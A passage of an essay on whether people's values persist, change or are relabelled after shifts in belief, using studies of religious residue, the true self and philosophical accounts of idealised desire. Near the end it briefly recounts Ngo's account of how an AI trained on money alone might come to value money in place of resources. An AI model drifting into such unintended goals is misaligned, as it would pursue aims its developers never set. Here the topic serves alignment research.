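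Other critics suggested that people believe in a good true self to flatter themselves or protect their reputations. Strohminger replied in the Cognition and Culture discussion that people judge others favourably too. But the evidence for essentialism is also incomplete. A reviewer of Lee and Feldman's replication asked them not to cite the reviewer's own 2019 paper as evidence that essentialism explains belief in a *good* true self, because its studies had not examined beliefs about morality (*Reply to decision letter #372*, Peer Community in Registered Reports).

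The two interpretations are compatible, because one concerns whether the true self exists and the other why people believe in it. Essentialism is more useful for history because it also covers institutions. If people see a nation's good laws as its essence, a Catholic who thinks moderate interest is fair may likewise see concern for the poor as the essence of the old ban on usury, and the ban itself as superficial. Noonan explained the ban in this way too, although he supported his account with documents.

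### Faraci and Shoemaker's challenge

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people generally assume others are good deep down. They asked 307 people about Tom, a committed racist who sees a Black man fall in the street. In two versions Tom spits on the man, and in the other two he helps him up despite his beliefs. In each pair, one Tom was brought up to be racist, and the other had learned to respect everyone but chose racism as an adult.

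Readers thought that spitting on the man expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up with racist teaching, but they did not think this about helping the man. This fits the theory of the good true self, but the ratings of the two Toms who had learned respect as children are harder to explain with it. In the earlier version of the experiment, readers gave the one who spat about 6.7 out of 7 for blame and the one who helped only about 4.3 for praise. If people assume that everyone is good deep down, they should have seen the spitting as less truly Tom's than the helping, and so blamed him less for spitting than they praised him for helping.

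A defender could reply that spitting on someone is more bad than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker accept that this is possible, but point to a similar pattern in Knobe's earlier research on a company boss who does not care how his policy affects the environment. When the policy harms the environment, people say he did so intentionally, but when it helps, they do not. However, both comparisons rely on judgments of blame, praise or intention, which may differ from judgments about the true self.

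Their alternative is that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they can easily find an outside cause for bad behaviour, such as a racist upbringing. Conservatives can think of the Christian Mark's desires as unruly emotions that have overtaken him, and liberals can attribute his beliefs to what others taught him. People can't easily find such a cause for the boss's behaviour.

People who look back on their own society can often find outside causes too. O'Neil blamed inadequate economics for the Church's mistake about interest, and others might blame the lack of safe contraception for their great-grandparents' sexual morals. If Faraci and Shoemaker are right, people should be less willing to find a good value beneath an old practice when those who followed it had understood and rejected the alternative.

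### From strangers to a society's past

The relabelling view is about how a society describes its own past, whereas these experiments asked individuals about fictional strangers. Mark's conflict also involves no change over time. The stories about characters who change are closer to what the view describes, and so is some research on real lives. Strohminger and colleagues cite studies in which people saw improvements in themselves or others as discoveries of something that had always been there. But participants in the experiments already had their political views when they read about Ralph or Mark, while in the historical cases the change being judged helped form the values of the people judging it.

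According to the relabelling view, people call whichever values survived their "true values", but the experiments suggest that they use the term for values they approve of. These are usually the same, because most people approve of the values they have kept. In the stories about characters who got worse, however, the bad behaviour remained, and readers were less likely to call it true. Belloc's view of usury seems to be another example. He thought that the Church's real commitment was the ban on usury, which most Catholics had stopped observing, so the value he considered true had largely not survived.

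Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by describing to readers an invented society that had always valued two things together and later kept only one, and varying which one it kept. If readers call the surviving value the true one even when they dislike it, they are judging by survival. To show that real societies relabel their past, researchers would also need to ask the same people before and after a change what earlier generations had really valued, and see whether the answers moved with their own views. Because people misremember their old attitudes, the first answers would have to be recorded before the change. Comparing Catholics who accept contraception with Catholics who reject it would be easier, but it could not show whether their view of the past had shaped their view of contraception or the reverse.

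Even if researchers found all this, the people doing the relabelling might be right. A modern reader who approves of sex for pleasure will probably say that the wife in Mosher's survey really valued her enjoyment and had merely absorbed the ideal of abstinence. Perhaps she would have dropped the ideal as soon as she had reliable contraception. Suppose this was true of 60 of 100 wives who answered as she did. A reader who always chooses enjoyment would be right about those 60, but his answers would not distinguish them from the other 40.

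## What happens to values when people lose their religion

Many people who leave a religion lose the reasons they used to give for their values, and researchers can follow them to see whether they keep the values. It is too late to find out whether the wife in Mosher's survey would have dropped the ideal of abstinence once she no longer saw a reason for it.

Loss of faith is the standard human example of an ontology change. A Christian may think that adultery is wrong because it offends God, that suffering has a purpose and that she will answer for her life after death. If she stops believing in God, sin and the afterlife, her old reasons no longer refer to anything in her picture of the world. Catholics who came to accept interest on loans changed their picture of the world much less, because they still believed in the God whose law they were interpreting. Someone who loses her faith is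 more like Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot, which crashed when its model of the world was replaced, although she continues to function.

### Giving up ancestor worship

In an online discussion of ontological crises, one participant saw no difficulty in losing a belief in ghosts, because someone can want ghosts to be happy if there are any and still want this while believing there are none. Another replied with a harder case, a belief system that justifies almost everything by whether it makes the ancestors happy, and that depends on the ancestors still being around. They then listed four things a real person might do after losing that belief.

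A man might support his elderly mother, tend the family graves and refuse to sell the family's land, and justify all three by what the ancestors want. If he stops believing in the ancestors, he might **drop** every value he justified this way and pursue only his other values. This resembles what the replacement view predicts, except that no new value has to replace the old ones. It also partly fits the persistence view. If he would still want the ancestors to be happy supposing they existed, he has lost a belief rather than a value, like the mother who stops giving her baby a harmful tonic.

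A man who loses his religion might keep all the same values without their religious justification. If he would have supported his mother even without the religion, that value has persisted. But if he used to keep the land only for his ancestors' sake and now wants to keep it for its own sake, he has acquired a new value, even though his behaviour looks the same.

A man who stops believing that his ancestors are still there to be pleased might restate "making the ancestors happy" more abstractly, as preserving their memory or doing what they would have approved of. These could conflict if keeping the land would preserve his grandfather's memory, but his grandfather would have wanted him to sell it to pay for a child's schooling. He didn't need to choose between them while he believed he could still please his grandfather. If he now picks one and says it was what he had always meant, the relabelling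 view describes him well.

Finally, he might keep most of his values and **correct** the rest. The participant thought that ancestor worship may have warped some of his values and merely supplied a pleasant justification for others he already held. None of the three views fits this whole mixture, since some values would persist and others would go. He also has to sort them after losing the belief, probably using the values he holds by then, much as readers used their own to judge Ralph and Mark.

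### People who have left a religion

Daryl Van Tongeren, a psychologist at Hope College, and his colleagues study "religious residue", the thoughts, feelings and behaviour that remain after someone stops identifying with a religion. *Religious residue* (2021) compares people who were currently religious, formerly religious and never religious. Its first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom had left a religion.

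*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) reports a study in which participants rated how helpful they were to others, and whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well or mainly wanted to succeed themselves. In all three places studied, currently religious people scored highest, followed by formerly religious people and then never-religious people.

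A second study of 1,626 people in the same places also measured behavior. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer for 5 to 15 minutes of extra survey work. Donations followed the same order as before, but among those who agreed to the extra work, currently religious people offered more time than either of the other groups.

Young objects that participants had first answered questions about their religion, which may have reminded current and former believers that they were supposed to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the questionnaire covered many other subjects.

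The third study followed 31,604 people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2017. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among the non-religious. In any year, participants were much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave religion and stop. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people at one time, but those who left must also be compared with volunteers who stayed religious. If a quarter of the volunteers who left religion stopped volunteering within a year, that would suggest an effect of leaving only if a smaller share of those who stayed religious stopped.

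Young suggests that being a volunteer may be part of how people see themselves whether or not they are religious. If so, the habit of volunteering is not a residue of religion. That would be a problem for Van Tongeren's theory but would support the persistence view, because a value that never depended on religion can easily continue without it.

### Which values lasted

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) examines values directly, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values and data from the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed American teenagers for 10 or 11 years. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) covers five "moral foundations", or kinds of moral intuition, in samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people. The table also draws on *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in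 The Conversation in which some of the researchers summarise both projects.

| Value or moral concern | People who had left, compared with the religious | People who had left, compared with the never religious |
|---|---|---|
| Security, conformity, tradition | Lower | Higher |
| Benevolence | Lower | No clear difference |
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | Lower | Higher |
| Fairness | About the same | Higher |

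The pattern for security, conformity and tradition was strongest among former evangelical Protestants. It was weaker and less consistent among people who had left Catholicism, mainline Protestantism or other traditions.

*'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reports that people who had left religion also cared more about self-direction, hedonism and achievement than people who had never been religious. Religious residue doesn't easily explain this. Schwadel and colleagues speculate that some religious settings had held these values back and that leaving freed people to pursue them. A teenager who had secretly wanted more pleasure before leaving would then resemble a wife with latent demand for contraception, while one who only came to want it after leaving would have acquired a new value.

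The political views of people who leave religion show no residue of it. In *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), Van Tongeren and three colleagues combined eight samples totalling 11,017 people. Those who had left religion were more liberal than religious people. In the two samples that followed young people over time, those who had left had similar politics to people who had never been religious. Petrova (2025) explains in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* that the change didn't depend on how long ago they had left.

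People can change their politics without changing their values. Someone who opposed same-sex marriage only because she thought God forbade it can drop her opposition without caring any less about marriage or about other people. But someone else might have become more liberal to fit in with new friends, and a single question about political orientation can't distinguish between these cases.

A recent study using a different moral questionnaire did not find religious residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a research poster from Husson University, reports on 1,304 American adults who answered questions about cooperative values such as family duty, heroism and deference. The religious, formerly religious and never-religious groups did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that religion leaves a lasting mark on these values, but the values themselves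 may still last. If believers and lifelong unbelievers care equally about their families, people who leave a religion may go on caring about theirs.

### Whether the leavers were different beforehand

People who have left religion can score between believers and people who were never religious for several reasons. Suppose religious young adults rate the importance of tradition at 6 out of 7 on average, those who have left religion rate it at 5, and those who were never religious rate it at 4. The leavers may have averaged 6 as believers and then dropped to 5. They may have averaged 5 all along because they were less committed believers. Or they may have started at 4 and come to value tradition more as they grew older. Comparisons between groups, such as those in the table, are consistent with all three histories.

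Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues surveyed people before and after they left their religion. *Psychological changes during faith exit* covers 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left within three years. Participants completed the same questionnaires six times, according to the magazine The Psychologist. The values of those who left changed in much the same way as those of other Christians, except that they came to care more about stimulation, meaning excitement and novelty. Their belief in fate also rose more, and their religious outlook declined more.

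This study is the most direct evidence that values survive loss of faith, but it can't rule out small changes. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of this size, it would miss a real difference of a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) about half the time. Three years is also a short period, and some participants may have left their religion only months before the last questionnaire.

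These believers may also have depended less on religion for their values than most believers do. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians' church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015) followed 932 Chinese Christians and found that those who put more value on stimulation and power were more likely to leave later, so the people who left already differed from those who stayed. It also notes that most Chinese people do not grow up in families with a Judeo-Christian background, and that some first encounter Christianity at secondary school. Many participants may therefore have formed their values before they had any faith, and could return to them after losing it. The values of someone taught from childhood that every duty comes from God might change more.

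Even so, faith seems to have affected what Chinese Christians valued. In a survey of 3,248 Chinese people, being a Christian predicted that someone would come to value tradition more, and self-direction, hedonism and security less, about three years later. The differences between believers and others therefore don't come only from who chooses to believe.

The moment when someone leaves a religion is also hard to pinpoint. Among 1,144 religious American teenagers, attendance, prayer and the importance they gave to religion fell during adolescence, and those with steeper declines were more likely to leave later. A researcher who interviews a believer a year before she leaves may therefore be recording values that have already begun to change. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) uses 11 rounds of data from a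 Dutch sample of about 20,000, which makes gradual change easier to see, but it covers religious belief, personality and well-being, not values.

Some people may leave religion to stay faithful to a value. Schnabel (2025), in *America isn’t becoming less spiritual — it’s becoming differently spiritual*, argues that most Americans who felt a conflict between their own values and the demands of a religious institution have already left. The political data seem to point the other way. In a sample of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion tended to come before a move towards liberal politics, and earlier politics did not significantly predict leaving. Both accounts could still be true of the same person. A young woman may leave out of loyalty to her gay brother, whom her church condemns, and only later start to call herself a liberal, with that loyalty unchanged throughout.

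### Habits, lingering beliefs and time

In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, Van Tongeren gives three reasons why religion leaves a residue in people who abandon it. Religious ways of thinking are hard to shake off, people form habits, and they often keep the same friends. He mentions friends who are no longer religious but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say a blessing. The pause doesn't show that they still value thanking God. Similarly, someone who still helps at a church food bank may care about hungry people, or may go because his friends do. We would learn more by seeing whether he looked for similar work after moving to another city.

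Many people who leave a religion also keep some of its ontology. Van Tongeren notes that some reject a religion's rules or community but still privately believe in God, and that in 2014 about half of Americans without a religion were at least fairly certain that God exists. Gayman (2026) reports in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* that Schwadel has since found that unaffiliated Americans who believe in God are much more likely than other unaffiliated Americans to share the policy preferences of religious Americans. Like the physics students, these people are a poor test of whether values survive an ontology change.

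Fear can also keep people half believing in a religion they have left. In interviews for *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, one participant said that the idea of going to hell for leaving the Church "stuck with me and was terrifying". Someone who still half expects punishment may go on avoiding what the Church calls sin without valuing chastity for itself. The interviewees also mourned the loss of their basic beliefs, which had given them comfort and safety. Their grief doesn't show that their values were replaced, because they could miss that comfort and safety even if their values stayed the same.

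Other leavers may never have believed very much. Only 20% of the formerly religious people in the Husson University study said they had once been deeply committed to religious beliefs and practices. But people tend to remember their past selves as too similar to their present ones, so some may have forgotten how devout they were.

*Religious Identity and Morality* presents evidence from 2,071 young Americans that the effect of religion on moral foundations may wear off over time. The Conversation article states more firmly that people who leave religion grow more like those who were never religious the longer they have been out. If so, some values that seem to persist are slowly being replaced, and a survey two years after someone leaves would give a different answer from a survey after twenty.

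The young people in that study were all of similar ages, so those who had left religion longest ago had generally left youngest. Their shorter time in religion, rather than any fading of their values after they left, may explain why they resemble people who were never religious. Researchers would have to measure the same people's values several times after they left to tell which explanation is right.

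### Whether the central values lasted

Many people expect values to disappear along with belief. In a 2019 survey cited by The Conversation, 44% of Americans said that belief in God is necessary "to be moral and have good values". But in a May 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Americans without a religion said that being able to be moral without religion was an extremely or very important reason for not having one. However, people can consider themselves moral even if their values have changed. A woman who still values honesty but no longer values chastity can sincerely say that she lost nothing essential, because she no longer considers chastity part of morality.

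To find out whether people keep the values that mattered most to them, researchers would have to ask them to rank their own values while they still believed. The studies of residue instead compare how strongly people endorse values from a standard list. A Christian making her own list might well begin with loving God and loving her neighbour, which the Gospels call the greatest commandments. If she stopped believing in God, she could no longer love him in the same sense, though she might keep a more abstract version of that value, such as gratitude for being alive.

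The evidence is mixed on whether former believers still value loving their neighbour. They gave more to charity than people who had never been religious, and they scored higher on care. But among the young Americans, they did not clearly value benevolence more. Religion's lasting effect was more consistent for security, conformity and tradition, especially among former evangelicals.

Few people who have left a church would say conformity was what they really valued in it. A former evangelical is more likely to say her faith was always about kindness. She may be right about herself, but the young Americans' answers suggest that the values people are proudest of keeping are not always the ones their religion most clearly shaped.

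## Whether there is a fact about what people truly valued

A former evangelical who says her faith was always about kindness is making a claim about her past, so it should be possible for her to be wrong. What would make her wrong depends on what a "true value" is. We can test several accounts of this on one example. One wife in Mosher's survey seems to have enjoyed sex but thought the ideal was to have it only for reproduction. Suppose she had later used reliable contraception and said in old age that she had always valued sex for its own sake.

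### Deeper values that stay constant

One defence of her claim is that only her surface values changed. In an online discussion of ontological crises, one participant suggested that people's core values are feelings, such as feeling loved instead of despised, or safe instead of threatened. People use their picture of the world to predict what will bring these feelings, so they can replace the picture and keep the values. On this account, the wife wanted love and safety all along. Abstinence kept her safe when sex could lead to a dangerous birth, and contraception later let her have sex safely.

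But the same description would have fitted her if she had given up sex at forty and devoted herself to the church, or if she had gone on to have six more children. In either case someone could say that she was looking for love and safety. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, makes this objection to fixed deep values in general in *Premise one* (2023). She imagines wanting a yellow box because she believes it contains chocolates, and losing interest when she learns that it is empty. Her liking for chocolates explains the change well. But someone can then explain that liking by a liking for tasty food, and that by a desire for pleasure, and can explain any change at all in this way. She concludes that this "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)". If a man called Garry comes to love poetry, saying that he was always after pleasure doesn't help anyone predict whether he will also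 come to like jazz.

We can always construct a value that never changes. For the wife, we could define a utility function that gives 1 for making exactly the choices she made, on the dates she made them, and 0 for anything else. She maximised this function all her life, but if she had lived differently, she would have maximised another that was just as constant. "Being loved" is a much more natural value, but the more kinds of behaviour it covers, the less it rules out. Stigler and Becker's constant tastes also risk ruling out too little.

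Researchers can test a claim about deep values if someone says beforehand what counts as satisfying those values. The participant who proposed the core feelings suggested that infants are born wanting to make their caregivers smile and gradually learn subtler signs of love. If researchers could identify the signs a woman responded to, they could refute the claim that her value persisted by showing that she no longer responded to them. Even if the claim passed this test, two wives with the same deep value might disagree about sex without procreation, because one may take a large family as a sign that she is loved and the other may take her husband's desire for her as the sign.

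### What a better-informed person would want

Other philosophers identify a person's true values with what she would want if she knew more. BEARS, an electronic review service at Brown University, explains the idea by analogy with colour. On a standard account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. On the analogous view, something is good for a person if it would look good to her once she was well informed about her options.

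Peter Railton developed an influential version. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he argued that people can investigate moral questions in much the same way as empirical ones. Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes his central thought experiment. It compares a person, A, with A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself. A+ is asked what he would want A to want. This may differ from what A+ wants for himself, since A+ has no use for a dictionary but might well want A to have one.

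Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. As the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) relays the story, Lonnie then happens to drink some clear soda, feels better, and over several trips comes to want such drinks when he feels ill abroad. The blog adds that he may come to want them even when he isn't dehydrated, so that the means has become an end.

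If the wife was like Lonnie, sex without the risk of pregnancy would have been good for her in 1892 whatever she thought of it, and she later came to want what was good for her. But Lonnie did not value lime soda while he was craving milk. Railton's account is about what is good for someone, and a woman's interests can stay the same while she replaces one value with another. Her claim in old age would be true if she meant that such sex had always been good for her, but could still be false if she meant that she had always valued it.

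In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that to value something is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. He takes a fully rational person to have no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent set of desires. On this account, the wife did value abstinence in 1892, but she may have been wrong about what she would desire if she were fully rational.

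Both accounts assume that there is one thing the wife would have wanted with full information. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life, and asks how we can compare the desires of the different people we would become. To be fully informed, the wife would need a vivid idea of both a childless marriage with safe sex and life with six children. What she wanted in the end could depend on which she experienced first, even though she would know the same facts. If she began with the childless marriage, she might grow used to the closeness and find the children an intrusion, but if she raised the children first, the childless house might seem empty.

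How she learned the facts could matter too. Loeb (1995) objects to the causal approach of such theories, which ask what a person would desire as a result of having the information. A film of a difficult birth may affect her differently from a table of mortality rates, even if both are accurate. David Sobel, whom Murphy (1999) quotes, adds that the limitations these theories remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The wife formed her values while she was afraid of pregnancy and unsure how to prevent it. Someone who had never been afraid or ignorant might be a poor guide to what mattered to her.

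Smith replies that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If the two orders of learning lead to different wishes, he can say that the wife has not finished reasoning. She could find out that the other order would have given her different wishes, and correct for its effect. This is possible, but nobody has shown that her corrections would not also depend on the order. One commenter under *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* expects people to diverge even after as much reflection as possible, with some choosing to stimulate their own reward systems and others refusing.

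A more modest reply requires convergence only under fairly normal conditions. In the same discussion, someone asks whether a person who tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and likes them had always liked them. Another commenter answers that the person did not value escamoles beforehand, but may have had tastes that would lead him to like them in almost any normal situation. Similarly, if nearly every ordinary route to better information would have led the wife to want sex apart from procreation, that is a real fact about her in 1892. If some routes would have led her towards wanting it and others away from it, she had no single idealised desire about it. Railton allows for this, since he says nobody can know in advance how determinate moral judgments are.

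A passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism* distinguishes idealised responses that track what is valuable from those that constitute it. If they only track it, a bad idealisation gives the wrong answer about a value that already existed, whereas if they constitute it, whoever chooses the idealisation helps to choose the value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she lets them. The wife never chose an idealisation, so if her great-granddaughter picks the one in which the wife welcomes contraception, she may be relabelling the wife's values in a more elaborate way.

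The best available test is to look at what happened to people who did learn more. If women in the wife's position had safe contraception, understood it and did not fear their husbands or neighbours, but still thought sex wrong unless it was open to children, that would be strong evidence against the claim that they had really valued sex for itself. Researchers could also compare women who learned about contraception before having children with otherwise similar women who learned afterwards. Lasting differences in what the two groups wanted would be evidence against the idea that people's values converge as they learn more.

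### Reading other people as mostly right

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to expect some continuity with any people we can understand. An interpreter can't work out what a stranger's words mean without some idea of what he believes, and she can't find out what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which she assumes that the stranger is mostly right by her own standards. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he imagines that a ketch sails past and a companion calls it a handsome yawl, which is a similar boat with its second mast in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently.

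Davidson later applied the same reasoning to values. If an interpreter could not recognise anything a stranger seemed to want as worth wanting, she would have no good reason to think she had identified his wishes. His argument gives some support to the persistence view. We could not discover that people in the past had values entirely unlike ours, because we would have no basis for attributing those values to them.

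This general agreement does not settle whether someone held a particular value. A secular reader who thinks that sex is good might decide that when the Victorian wife wrote about her "ideal" she meant the safest arrangement available. A Catholic reader might take her to be stating a moral truth. Each reads her charitably by his own standards and concludes that she agreed with him. The experiments on the true self suggest that people readily interpret even invented strangers this way.

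Charity also weakens the evidence for persistence, because a historian who assumed agreement in order to interpret a text can't count that agreement as a discovery. She can avoid some of this problem by following the philosopher Richard Grandy, who proposed that interpreters look for beliefs and desires that would make sense given a person's situation, including understandable mistakes. This approach leaves more room to conclude that values were replaced, since a woman surrounded by teachers who praised restraint could understandably have valued it for itself.

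To claim that a value persisted, an interpreter may have to treat many of the wife's remarks as mistaken or insincere. The interpreter should give up the claim if nothing in the wife's situation explains why she would make such remarks and a different value would easily make sense of them. Researchers could also give the same forms to readers with opposed views of sexual morality. If Catholic and secular readers agreed about what a woman valued, their own values would be less likely to explain the result.

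### The shortest description of a pattern of rewards

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a way to decide the question without asking who approves of what. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares a person's values to an invented object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist outside the video, but viewers can still learn about it, because the images are easiest to predict if we treat them as views of one thing. Wentworth and Lorell think that people learn about their own values from the reward signals in their brains, and that those values are real to the extent that a consistent set of them compactly describes the signals.

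This provides a test for change. If a viewer notices feathers on the object that were also there in earlier images, she has only learned more about it. If the earlier images consistently show one object and the later ones another, the object has changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of values changing, because the body begins to produce different rewards. By contrast, a man who thinks he wants power may find that he can't bear to hurt people to get it. If he would always have felt this way, his values stayed the same and he was wrong about them.

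We can make the comparison exact by measuring the length of each description in bits. The total length is the bits needed to state the values plus the bits needed to record whatever the values fail to predict. The figures below are invented and assume that one fixed set of values leaves 0.6 bits unexplained for each of a woman's reactions, while the other two descriptions each leave 0.15.

| Description of her values | Bits to state it | Total for 200 reactions | Total for 40 reactions |
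|---|---|---|---|
| One set throughout | 50 | 170 | 74 |
| Two sets and the date of the change | 108 (106 for the shorter record) | 138 | 112 |
| One set that depends on the risk of pregnancy | 70 | 100 | 76 |

With 200 reactions, two sets of values compress the record better than one fixed set, but a single set that takes account of risk compresses it best. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post gives a similar example. Rats usually dislike very salty food but seek it out when their bodies lack salt. It is simpler to say that they always value having the right amount of salt than to say that their values change. Likewise, the compression account would favour persistence if the wife's reactions to sex followed the risk of pregnancy, and replacement if they changed while the risk stayed the same and the record was long enough.

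With only 40 reactions, the simplest description scores best overall even though it predicts worst. Describing a second set of values takes extra bits, so a short record by default favours the conclusion that values persisted. Few people in the past left close to 200 dated reactions.

The result also depends on the language of the description. "Intimacy" is a short word for a modern reader, but someone using the vocabulary of 1450 might need a paragraph to express it. Switching between two sufficiently rich languages changes the total lengths by at most a fixed amount, so the choice matters little when the record is long enough but can decide the result when it is short. After an ontology change, the two sides may disagree about which language to use.

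Rewards have one advantage over choices as evidence. If a woman could only choose sex and children together, her choices revealed only their combined value, as in the worked example of a bundled value. But her pleasure in sex and in a child came at different times, so a record of her rewards might have separated the two values. Nobody made such a record, and Mosher's forms contain only what the women chose to write.

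Even with a full record, someone would have to judge which rewards reflect true values, because Wentworth and Lorell allow that some rewards are misleading. They treat a drug rush as interference, like a television screen turning half blue. A critic commenting on *We Don't Know Our Own Values* asks whether enjoying pornography is also interference or part of someone's true values, and argues that no evidence could settle it "even in principle". People could likewise dispute whether contraception lets couples have what they wanted or triggers a reward that properly belongs to making a family.

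Another commenter, under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, distinguishes between finding something good and finding it good that one pursues it. The wife seems to have enjoyed sex and disapproved of seeking it. The reply is that the two produce different rewards, so a good description would include both. For the wife, it would list both her enjoyment and restraint as things she valued, without picking out either as her true value. The compression account may also not apply to her at all. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people's rewards may not compress well, and that a sceptic about values would then be right.

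### Accounts on which values really change

Ammann argues directly that values change. People have limited minds and do not start out with a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet situations they have never evaluated. She thinks that forming a view of something new must involve a change of values, because otherwise everyone would already have had a hidden value for everything they would ever come across. One of her examples is contraception, which raised new questions and changed attitudes to marriage, sex and women's place in society.

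Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. Someone who gives up meat after coming to care about animals **replaces** a value, and someone who learns to value compassion while still valuing courage **develops** a new one. A woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements, **refines** the value she had. Defenders of persistence usually have refinement in mind. Ammann still counts it as change if the woman could have refined her value differently, for instance by deciding that white lies are acceptable. If only one outcome was possible, Ammann accepts that the value may have unfolded rather than changed.

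We can test whether a value persisted by comparing people who started with the same feelings. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If children with the same early feelings end up with different positions, neither position was already present in those feelings. Anglicans and Catholics both condemned contraception at first and later diverged, which suggests that their shared tradition did not settle the matter, though they may already have differed in other ways. The test is also less decisive for individuals, because one can always say that a person had a constant disposition to become a pacifist in one setting and not in another.

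In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025), the philosopher of technology Philip Nickel examines whose values change. He criticises what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which most people in a society exchange one set of values for another. His example is the shift from chastity and fidelity to sexual freedom and expression, brought about partly by the contraceptive pill. He thinks such changes happen, but adds two other patterns.

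In emergent change, people adopt values for a new activity without giving up old ones. Nickel imagines a teenager in 1990s California who learns to value open access and playful anonymity online. He had no earlier values about the internet to replace. Similarly, many people who grew up with the pill may never have held the older sexual values. Evidence that a society's values changed is therefore not evidence that any individual's values did.

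In differential change, groups start from different values and move in different directions. Nickel argues that the standard story of the sexual revolution does not fit many African Americans and evangelicals. After slavery, Black Americans had only recently and insecurely regained control over having children. Forced sterilisation and the pill then became part of a history in which others stigmatised their fertility. Having children could mean something different to a family with that history than to the professors' wives in Mosher's survey, so it is risky to generalise about what "people" truly valued before contraception.

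Nickel also uses John Dewey's distinction between valuing and values. Valuing is an immediate positive or negative reaction, while a value is something people have put into words and can argue about. For example, people disliked the internet's permanent record of their past before anyone spoke of a "right to be forgotten". By this distinction, the wife was valuing sex when she enjoyed it, but she may not yet have had sexual fulfilment as a value. Her reaction could have persisted while the value was new. Nickel chooses concepts of value change for how well they explain conflicts and controversies, and does not claim that this distinction describes a deeper reality.

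In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes how a new value can absorb old ones. He defines the process as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He is mainly interested in how AI systems might acquire harmful goals, but he begins with people. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity, and utilitarians treat many ordinary moral intuitions as special cases of promoting welfare. People want something simpler in both cases, but their beliefs must also fit the data, while with values they try to preserve what they already cared about, a tendency Ngo calls conservatism.

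A person who has done this will naturally describe her past in terms of the new value. Suppose the wife once approved of sex for having children, for comforting her husband and for keeping the marriage close, and disapproved of it during Lent and after her last child. If she later decides that sex is good when it expresses love, that explains why she approved of it for comfort and closeness, and perhaps for having children, but she has to explain away the two prohibitions. In old age she may say that she had always meant love, and the claim will seem right because most of her earlier judgments fit it.

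We can check how well a principle fits a person's earlier judgments by listing them before choosing the principle, then counting those it gets wrong. A principle that fits 19 of 20 is much more likely to describe her old value than one that fits 11. But several principles may fit the old judgments equally well and differ on new cases. Ngo describes how a value can become narrower without anyone noticing. If an AI that values acquiring resources trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing money, since both values earn the same reward there. A wife who valued family life as a whole might similarly come to value mainly her children, or mainly her husband, during the years when she had both.

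### Where there is no fact to find

The accounts can differ about the wife without contradicting one another. Sex without procreation may have been good for her and given her pleasure even though she sincerely disapproved of it. Someone who knew all this, and what she would have chosen under various conditions, might still ask what she *truly* valued. Unless he can say what further difference the answer would make, he is asking which description to use.

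The wife's values may themselves have been indeterminate. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values depend on how they divide up the possibilities as well as on the worth their brains assign to actions and outcomes. If the wife never thought of sex and children as separate possibilities, she may have had no value for either alone. Contraception would then have changed what she could value before it changed how much she valued any of it.

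A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work also doubts that there is always a fact about what someone would have wanted if she had known more, since no such world exists to check. As a general objection this goes too far, because we have good evidence that a glass would have broken if dropped, and equally good evidence that a woman who begged three doctors for a way to avoid pregnancy would have accepted a safe one. The doubt is stronger where nothing about the person favours one answer over another.

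Davidson thought that some differences between interpretations are harmless, like the difference between giving a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. If two accounts of the wife's values predict the same choices and feelings in every possible situation, they may differ only in this way. If one predicts that she would have welcomed safe contraception and the other that she would have refused it, they disagree about her, and one is right only if something about her made it so. If her answers changed with the wording of the question, and nothing else in her life favoured either account, it would be false both that she had held her later value all along and that she had always valued abstinence more.

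### What a testable claim of persistence needs

A claim that a value survived a change can be wrong in an interesting way only if it excludes something. It should meet several conditions:

- Someone describes the value before the outcome is known, or from earlier records alone.
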